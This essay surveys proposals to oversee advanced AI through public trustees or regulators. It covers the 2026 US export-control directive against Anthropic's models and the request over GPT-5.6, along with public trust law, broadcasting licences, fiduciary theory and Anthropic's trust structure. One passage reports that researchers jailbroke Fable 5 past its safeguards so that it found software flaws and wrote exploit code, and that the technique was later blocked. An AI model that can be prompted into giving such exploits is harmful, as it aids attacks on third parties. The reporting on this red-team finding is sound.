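# Public trustees and regulatory agencies for overseeing advanced AI

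## Who oversees advanced AI now, and what trustees and regulators are

Public trustees and regulatory agencies are two kinds of institution that officials, scholars and AI companies have proposed for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A trustee would hold something of value in the industry, such as shares or licences, and use it for the public's benefit. A regulatory agency would supervise developers under law without changing ownership, and would have the power to test their models or stop a release. Both ideas gained support in 2026, when the US government twice restricted new models but had no permanent body to do so.

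No federal agency in the United States has a standing mandate from Congress to approve, inspect or recall AI models. Oversight is divided among several bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. The department's export-control bureau can restrict which foreigners receive a technology, and first used that power on a chatbot in June 2026. A White House task force has been working since October. Some states, including California and New York, require developers to publish safety information.

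### Holding and commanding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws and proposals variously define the category by the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, or test scores. Most people encounter a frontier model as the strongest model in a paid chatbot subscription. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a frontier model in June 2026.

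A trustee is a person or body that holds property or power and must use it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. For example, an aunt who looks after her late brother's savings until his daughter turns eighteen is a trustee. A beneficiary is a person or group the trustee must serve, such as a retired teacher who draws a pension from a fund. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another party and to put that party's interests first. A lawyer who sells a client's house owes the client this duty, so she may not quietly buy the house herself at a low price.

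A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature has given power to make rules, inspect, license or punish in one field. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether a new medicine may be sold. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, under a public agency's supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices US brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA.

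A trustee holds something for others, while a regulator has power to give orders to people who hold things for themselves. A trustee who holds a block of flats for a family decides on the repairs herself, and she must decide for the family's good. A building inspector can order a landlord to mend the stairs because a statute gives him that power, but the landlord still runs the building for profit. The two roles therefore need different safeguards. A trustee's beneficiaries need a way to enforce her loyalty, while a landlord needs to know what the inspector may order, on what grounds, and where to complain.

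In the United States, oversight of advanced AI in 2026 consisted almost entirely of regulation, and nobody held the models in trust for the public. Officials gave orders, or made requests that closely resembled orders, and Congress had passed no statute for the purpose.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned to sign a version in May but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, after what Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe as a few last-minute calls. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), but the final version allows 30.

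The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for government access to AI models and a classified set of tests for the models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that receive a model ahead of everyone else. The government therefore gets access earlier than press accounts suggest, since they usually place the 30 days before public release.

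Trump expressly ruled out reading the order's section on model releases as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this disclaimer applies only to that section. He also gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Elsewhere, the order leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

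### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. This cut off the British government's AI Security Institute while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

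The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back to customers the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed officials, but also stops more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic published commitments on the same day to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to give quick notice of serious ways round those safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. No statute required these commitments, which the company presents as partly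 existing practice and partly new offers.

Understanding how the directive worked means asking who made the decision, what evidence they used, which law they acted under, what notice they gave, and what appeal was available. Anyone designing an overseer has to answer the same five questions, because they will come up with every refusal or recall.

Lutnick signed the letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed it. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but do not have to approve an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence (S&P Global, 2026). It is less clear who prompted Lutnick. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,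 had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, and said only that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique gave access to a working cyber weapon. He also said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the hole or withdraw the model, and wrote the letter only when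 Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the government published no findings. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June. Kessler told the committee that assessing models is CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the order. But Anthropic is an interested party, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

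The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when an item may reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter went much further than the second provision, covering foreign nationals of every country.

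It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the government's best reply. Rivals can "distil" a model by sending it a great many questions and training their own system on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this argument strained, because the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though engineers can, with much labour, reconstruct the source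 code from it. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. That was enough to make Anthropic comply the same evening, though it is doubtful that it would have been enough in court.

Commerce gave no formal notice of the order, which took effect at once. Is-informed letters exist to avoid the delay of rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce does not publish these letters, and the public could read the one to Anthropic only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's customers had no warning, though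 Anthropic itself had an informal one if Sacks is right.

The only known legal challenge to the controls came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic was not a party, and told The Next Web that it was grateful for the administration's partnership in resolving the matter. Anthropic had clear reasons not to sue. A lawsuit can take months, each day without its best product hurt the company, and the people it would have sued were the ones who could restore the product. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. An appeal is of little use to a developer if the harm comes before the ruling, and this will be true of any agency whose orders take effect before a hearing.

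### The request over GPT-5.6

The second intervention began while Fable 5 was still offline. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

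On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview at the government's request, for partners whose names the company had shared with officials. In OpenAI's own tests, the model stayed below the top cyber-risk level in the company's safety policy. The company objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. CAISI then ran further tests, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington. On 7 July, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration told OpenAI it could go ahead. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

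A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. That is correct on paper, which makes the GPT-5.6 case harder to judge than the directive. Two White House offices and a cabinet secretary were involved, so it is unclear who decided. Nobody cited a law, and formally there had only been a conversation, so there was nothing to appeal.

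OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier, after a request that Anthropic had, by Sacks's account, turned down. In July a member of the House committee asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The framework is therefore voluntary only in a limited sense, since companies that decline it risk an export-control letter.

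### Two readings of June

Many observers concluded from the episode that the country needs a standing body. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington means to treat frontier models as national-security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress must supply standards and a defined process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of making rules that apply to everyone. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* drew a similar lesson and added that allied governments, which had come to rely on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, lost it overnight. Even Anthropic wanted more law, accepting in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory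 process based on technical facts.

Others saw the directive as a government attempt to control AI and the companies that make it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called it "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI and centralization of control". Some evidence supports this view. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two sides were already in court when the directive was issued. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export control. At the time, the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies in the same way.

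*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China, reached a related conclusion by a different argument. Anthropic had aligned its policy proposals with the aims of American national strategy and had called for strict testing rules, which, in the paper's view, would also burden smaller rivals. The directive then hurt Anthropic's own global business. The paper argues that a company that relies on state power may itself be restricted when that power expands.

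The GPT-5.6 request weakens the charge that the directive was simply a vendetta, since within two weeks the administration also restrained Anthropic's main rival for a similar reason. It does not rule out a vendetta, because OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. Either Sacks's version or favouritism could explain the difference. With no published findings or stated threshold, even an honest official could not have proved his good faith, which seems to me the episode's strongest argument for a standing body.

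It is an argument for rules and reasons, however, and an agency does not guarantee either.

CAISI already existed in June, but that did not lead to a public finding. A new agency would also answer to the same president, and would turn an improvised power to switch off models into a permanent one. Thierer's worry applies to that agency as much as to the letter. But the lack of a regulator did not stop the government from intervening. Commerce used an export law in which Congress had set no test for a dangerous model and no timetable for a decision. In the government's favour, it acted three days after launch, which few ordinary licensing systems could do. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks believed, a slower process would have been worse.

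### From the stalled order to the new Congress

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable. By then, the heads of the leading AI companies were publishing their own proposals for oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. The administration leaned towards Hassabis's model. According to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it.

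By August a draft executive order was circulating inside the administration. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen it and spoke to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order had stalled, according to the headline. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended the idea as a better match for the pace of AI than ordinary federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published an attack on self-regulatory organisations as opaque private bodies exercising powers that belong in government.

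Trump took a different course in the autumn, when he met the heads of the AI companies at the White House and said that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Its members all hold other jobs, and Congress has given it no powers of its own.

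By mid-October the task force had started work, with 120 days to report, and had told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The deadline falls in February 2027, after Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, take control in January. A statute creating a regulator would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

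## Whether AI developers can be treated as trustees for the public

A law that puts special duties on AI developers needs a reason for singling them out. The obvious reason is that their products may do harm. Another argument is that because developers built their models from the public's writing, publicly funded research and a great deal of electricity, they hold something that belongs to everyone and should manage it for everyone's benefit.

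American law contains older arguments of this kind. Courts have used the public trust doctrine to protect harbours, lakes and beaches. Under the public trustee model, a broadcaster's licence to use the airwaves carries a duty to serve the public interest. Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, has proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" that owe loyalty to the people whose data they hold. An AI proposal based on the wrong model may impose the duty on the wrong party or require that party to serve the wrong people.

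### Harbours and shores

In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront, out to a mile from shore. The grant covered more than a thousand acres, over three times the area of the city's outer harbour. The bill originally granted the land to the city, but the railroad took the city's place before the bill passed. The legislature repealed the grant in 1873, but the railroad maintained that it still owned the land. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892).

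The Court reasoned that a state holds the bed of a navigable lake in trust for its people, unlike land it means to sell, so that they can sail, trade and fish there without obstruction by private parties. The state may grant parcels for wharves, which help navigation, and parcels whose loss does no substantial harm to the public's interest in the rest. But it may not give up control of a whole harbour, and if it tries, a later legislature can take the harbour back. The justices admitted that they could cite no earlier case against such a grant, but they believed that no company had ever gained control of a great city's harbour before.

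The trustee here is the state of Illinois, and its people are the beneficiaries. The railroad, which was never a trustee, had received something that the state had no right to give away permanently.

*The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax* (Blumm and Schwartz, 2021) traces the doctrine back to Roman law, which treated the air, flowing water and the seashore as common to all. Lawyers had largely forgotten it by the time Joseph Sax, a law professor, revived it in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970). Disputes over highways, parks and offshore oil leases had led Americans to begin suing the agencies that were supposed to protect the public interest. Sax wanted courts to be suspicious whenever a government took a resource that anyone could use and turned it over to narrower or private uses.

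One of Sax's examples came from Massachusetts, where an agency had leased about half of a 9,000-acre state park to a ski developer. Five citizens sued, and in 1966 the state's highest court struck down the lease because the legislature had never plainly authorised a commercial venture on the land. The court left it to the legislature to decide, in view of voters, whether a ski resort was a good idea. Sax thought this was the right job for a court.

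Courts have since applied the doctrine well beyond harbours. Blumm and Schwartz, who favour the expansion, describe its use for groundwater in Hawaii and for ocean beaches in New Jersey, where a private beach club had to admit the public. A federal trial court in Oregon accepted that the government might hold the atmosphere in trust, but an appeals court ended that case in 2020 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. James Huffman, a law professor and the doctrine's most persistent critic in their account, argues that courts have largely rejected Sax's invitation.

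Even the most far-reaching of these cases concerns a natural resource. If a state gave one company the whole flow of a river to cool its data centres, a resident could bring a credible public trust claim over the river, mainly against the state. She could not use the doctrine to challenge the models the company trained there. The New Jersey beach club comes closest to a private party with public duties, but it only had to let people in, not run the club for their benefit.

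### The bargain with broadcasters

Broadcasting supplies a better precedent for a duty that falls on a private company. Congress required radio to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" in the Radio Act of 1927 and kept the requirement in the Communications Act of 1934. The Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), restated the theory in a public notice on 28 May. Its argument has four steps:

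1. The radio spectrum is a public resource, and physics limits how much of it there is.
2. More people want to broadcast than the spectrum has room for, and stations that share a frequency drown one another out.
3. The government therefore has to pick one applicant for each channel in an area and shut out the others. It gives the winner exclusive use, free of charge.
4. In return, the winner owes service to the community in which it broadcasts.

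The gift in the third step is large. The FCC notes that television stations pay nothing for the frequencies they use, while a 2017 auction of former television frequencies for wireless broadband raised $19.8 billion.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this bargain as constitutional in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The FCC had ordered a radio station to give Fred Cook time to answer a personal attack on air, and broadcasters argued that such orders violated their freedom of speech. The Court reasoned that if a hundred people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, ninety must stay off the air, so none of the ten licensees can claim a constitutional right to be chosen over the others. The government may therefore require a licensee to act as "a proxy or fiduciary" for those who are shut out. The Court also held that a licence is a temporary privilege and that the rights of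 viewers and listeners come before those of the station.

In broadcasting, the company is the trustee and its local audience is the beneficiary. The FCC enforces the duty. It can fine a station, renew its licence for a short term or on conditions, require it to apply for renewal early, or order a hearing on the licence. Individual audience members have much less power over the station. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court held that stations need not accept paid editorial advertisements, even though the public has a right to be informed.

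Each step has its critics. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked several of them in its *Comments to the FCC Regarding Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations*, a response to an earlier FCC notice of November 2025. ITIF argues that the statute tells the Commission to grant licences when doing so serves the public interest, but puts no such general duty on the stations. It also denies that scarcity justifies government supervision of programmes. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959 that markets routinely allocate scarce things, so the state could sell frequencies and leave the buyers alone.

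Harold Feld, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, answers that a licence is scarce in an unusual way. In a debate on the Technology Policy Institute's *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025), he noted that the government could double the number of television licences by halving the width of a channel. A manufacturer who cannot get gold or rare earths can look for a substitute, but someone without a licence is not allowed to broadcast at all. Feld's distinction is a good test for AI because developers use many scarce things, most of which are scarce in the way gold is.

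### The four steps applied to AI

The third step is the most problematic. Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train a model, so the government has not picked the developers or shut out their rivals. The FCC says in the notice that internet and cable services carry no duty like a broadcaster's, because they do not involve "the government picking and excluding speakers". Chatbots reach their users over the internet. The government's actions in June 2026 do not change this, because the export-control letter took two of Anthropic's models away from their users but gave no other company the sole right to offer one.

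A supporter of the argument could reply that the government provides other things developers need. The case for each is different.

Training data is public in the sense that members of the public made it, but the state does not own it. A novelist owns her novel and a forum user owns his posts, so if a company owes anything for using them, it owes those writers, under copyright or contract. One company's copy also does not use the text up, because a rival can train on the same web page. The argument for treating developers as trustees is much stronger if a government has the data and gives it to one company alone. If a national health service let only one developer train on its patient records, it would exclude every other developer, and patients could reasonably ask what they were getting in return.

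Publicly funded research passes the first step because taxpayers paid for it, but fails the second because anyone can read a published paper. Public funding may justify asking the industry for money, perhaps through taxes or shares held for the public, but it does not show that the government has put a particular company in a privileged position.

Power, land and chips are the AI inputs most like radio spectrum, because one company's use of them keeps others from using them. A data centre that takes the last spare capacity on a power line leaves none for the factory next door. But much of this property is private. A chipmaker sells its chips to whoever will pay, and a developer who is priced out can look for another supplier, wait, or build a smaller model. Export licences restrict which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, but they do not reserve the chips for a chosen American company.

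Federal land is a better fit. If the government leases a site to one developer, it gives that company exclusive use of a scarce public resource, as it does when it licenses a television channel. The same would be true if it rationed chips in a shortage or gave one laboratory most of the time on a public supercomputer.

The price then matters, because a broadcaster owes service in return for a free channel, whereas a developer that pays full market rent for a site has already given the public something in exchange. This argument is weaker if the developer got the land cheaply, and it may fail if the developer bought the lease from an earlier tenant. Feld makes this point about station owners who bought their licences from one another. They feel they have paid, but the money went to the previous owner, and the duty came with the licence.

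Whether a developer owed a duty of this kind would also depend on who owned the land and have little to do with risk. A lease could reasonably require a developer to give university researchers some computing time or to protect the local water supply. But it would be a strange place for rules about a model's cyber capabilities, because a company that trained an equally capable model on private land would escape them.

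Perhaps AI developers could be treated as trustees even if the state has given them nothing, because the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model are so dominant. *Red Lion* offers some support, since the Court was worried about private censorship in a medium that was not open to everyone. Feld reads the end of the opinion as allowing regulation to continue for a while even if scarcity disappeared, because the established stations would still be so powerful. But in 1974 the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, even though few people could have afforded to start a rival to the *Miami Herald*. As the law stands, the difference is that the government licensed the broadcasters but not the *Herald*.

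If Congress required a licence for frontier models, that alone would not make developers trustees for the public. A state grants driving licences to people who pass its test, without capping the number of drivers or requiring them to transport the public. A safety licence for AI would work in the same way, and every developer that met the standard could have one. The licence would be justified by the danger of the product, as it is for medicines, and could be strict without any theory of public ownership. Trusteeship would add a positive duty to serve the public, which needs a further justification, such as the state having given developers something scarce.

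### The dispute over the public interest standard

Supporters of the public trustee model should also consider its recent history in broadcasting. The FCC's notice of May 2026 listed many settled duties, such as keeping public files on the issues a station covers, giving rival candidates equal opportunities, and avoiding hoaxes and indecency. But the notice also warned that the Commission would "not hesitate" to make sure that a station did its duty or to give the privilege of a licence to someone who would. A month earlier, the FCC had ordered Disney's ABC to file for early renewal of all its station licences.

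Feld and Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, debated the standard in October 2025. They disagreed about it, but both disliked how the agency was using it. Feld said the FCC had "hijacked" a sound idea and was threatening stations over content it disfavoured. Congress had given the power to an independent commission and forbidden it to censor, but in his view those safeguards had failed. He believes the agency used its review of the Paramount-Skydance merger to extract changes at CBS.

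Hazlett thinks the "public interest" standard never had much substance to hijack. He says that Clarence Dill, the senator who wrote the 1927 act, later explained that the phrase was the loosest standard that courts would accept. Hazlett lists earlier uses of it, including threats against socialist stations and a long campaign against cable television. He says the FCC held cable back for about 15 years to protect the profits of the broadcasters it regulated.

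FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty gave the best defence in *Finding the Angel of the Public Interest* (2026), a speech to broadcasters in April. She pointed out that many of the duties are quite specific. Statutes and rules require closed captions, emergency alerts and the identification of sponsors, and decades of rulings have defined much of the rest. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Red Lion*, where it found that past rulings had made the contested rules precise enough. But the justices also said that they would face more serious questions if the official government view came to dominate the airwaves.

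Trusty's defence works for the duties she lists, but the dispute is over unlisted duties, and there the history favours Hazlett. In practice, an agency's leaders decide what an open-ended duty to serve the public means, and those leaders change with elections. The risk would be greater for AI because chatbots regularly answer questions about politics. An official with a general power to judge whether a developer served the public interest could object to what its model told voters about the president. A legislature that wanted trustees would do better to specify their duties, such as reporting serious incidents within a fixed number of days.

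Careful drafting would not remove the danger, as Feld himself showed. The Federal Trade Commission approved the merger of two large advertising groups only after they agreed to stop steering business away from conservative media. It did this through ordinary merger review, without using any public-interest statute.

Trustees also tend to ask for something in return. Trusty quoted Michael Powell, a former FCC chairman, who told broadcasters in 2004 that either they were different, which justified government support, or they were not. She concluded that the FCC must help stations to thrive. AI developers with a formal duty to the public could make the same request, and might ask for protection from cheaper competitors without that duty. Cable television's long wait suggests that a regulator might agree.

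### Loyalty to users

Balkin's idea has a narrower aim. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of a relationship with another person, as doctors and lawyers do. Balkin and Zittrain give three reasons for including digital companies: people can hardly do without them, they collect information that could hurt their users, and they can watch their users far more easily than their users can watch them. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin makes the same point in terms of dependence and vulnerability.

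The theory also has a constitutional purpose. Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries Good Framework Bad Solution* explains that American courts have sometimes treated a company's use of customer data as protected speech, which makes privacy laws hard to defend. Balkin hoped to avoid this problem by basing the company's duty on a relationship of trust, like the one between lawyers and clients, because laws that stop lawyers from gossiping about their clients have never been seen as censorship.

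Chatbots suit this theory well. If a man told a chatbot about his debts and his divorce, and the company behind it were his fiduciary, the company could not use what he said to steer him towards a lender that paid it a commission. The security expert Bruce Schneier proposed a similar idea in *AI and Trust* (2023). He warns that people will treat AI assistants as friends when they are services, and that the assistants may act as "double agents" for the companies behind them. He wants the law to place fiduciary duties on the people and companies that control AI, as it does on doctors and accountants.

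The company owes this duty of loyalty only to its users. If a stranger uses its chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the patients cannot complain of disloyalty, because the company owed its loyalty to the intruder, who was its customer, and not to them. A lawyer may not help a client commit a crime, and no doubt an AI company could not either, but the rule that forbids it protects the public and does not arise from the relationship with the client or user. Most of the dangers that prompted the government to act in June 2026 were dangers to third parties, and a duty of loyalty to users would have done little to reduce them.

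Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, doubt that the duty would work even for users. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by watching its users and selling access to them, the directors would have to serve two groups whose interests conflict. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) also raise a larger worry, that the label would encourage complacency about the dominant platforms' power and lead lawmakers to give up too soon on stronger public regulation.

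Balkin replies to the first point that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit. A duty to users would be one more legal limit on how a company may earn money, like a rule against selling contaminated food, and shareholders have no right to profits from breaking it. This seems legally correct, provided that a legislature or a court has actually imposed the duty. But a company that depends on advertising revenue would still gain from interpreting its duty of loyalty as narrowly as it could, so the duty would need an enforcer with access to the company's systems. Khan and Pozen's second worry is in effect about whether lawmakers would bother to create one.

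Besides loyalty, Schneier wants public AI models, built by universities, non-profit groups or governments and accountable to voters as well as to the market. A public body that owned such a model would have no shareholders to satisfy and could be a trustee in the ordinary sense, holding the model for the public.

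## Trustees and public funds that hold power in AI companies

The trustees who hold power over advanced AI today sit inside private companies. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. Politicians have proposed a public fund that would own a large part of the whole industry. How much any of these bodies can do depends on who appoints them, what they may decide, who can remove them or change the rules they operate under, and who can sue them.

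### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form makes it hard for investors to sue a board that delays a profitable model for safety reasons, but it does little to make a reluctant board delay one. Anthropic therefore created a trust to choose directors.

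*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees held a special class of shares, Class T, that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the current terms. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its Class T stock has no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

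That majority is four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The existing trustees fill any vacancy by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says they also consult the company about new trustees, who cannot have a financial stake in it.

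*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports this view. Their lack of a safety background may matter less when their main job is choosing directors than it would if they had to judge a model themselves.

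In practice, Anthropic's seven co-founders control the other three seats. They jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many ordinary shares the company issues. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%.

The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, but its control over one of those seats is limited. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report, says that if the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors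 on nominating committees but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

Suppose the trustees wanted to replace the director in that seat because he had voted to release a risky model. If the committee objected and the employees agreed with it, he would stay. The trust could then count on only three directors, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

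The trustees have also left some of their power unused. A director they had chosen resigned in May 2026, and they had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. During those months, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

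The S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* report published a few days before the filing, describes a stronger trust that can block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. This description may partly reflect the trust's right to early warning. The pre-listing charter required the company to tell the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trustees time to act through their directors.

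It is less clear what would happen before an ordinary product launch. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave launch decisions to the board. A worried trustee could call a director or begin to replace one, but replacing a director could easily take until after the launch.

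### Ending the trust, or suing it

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained power. This was hard for outsiders to check; loops found no such override in the company's pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

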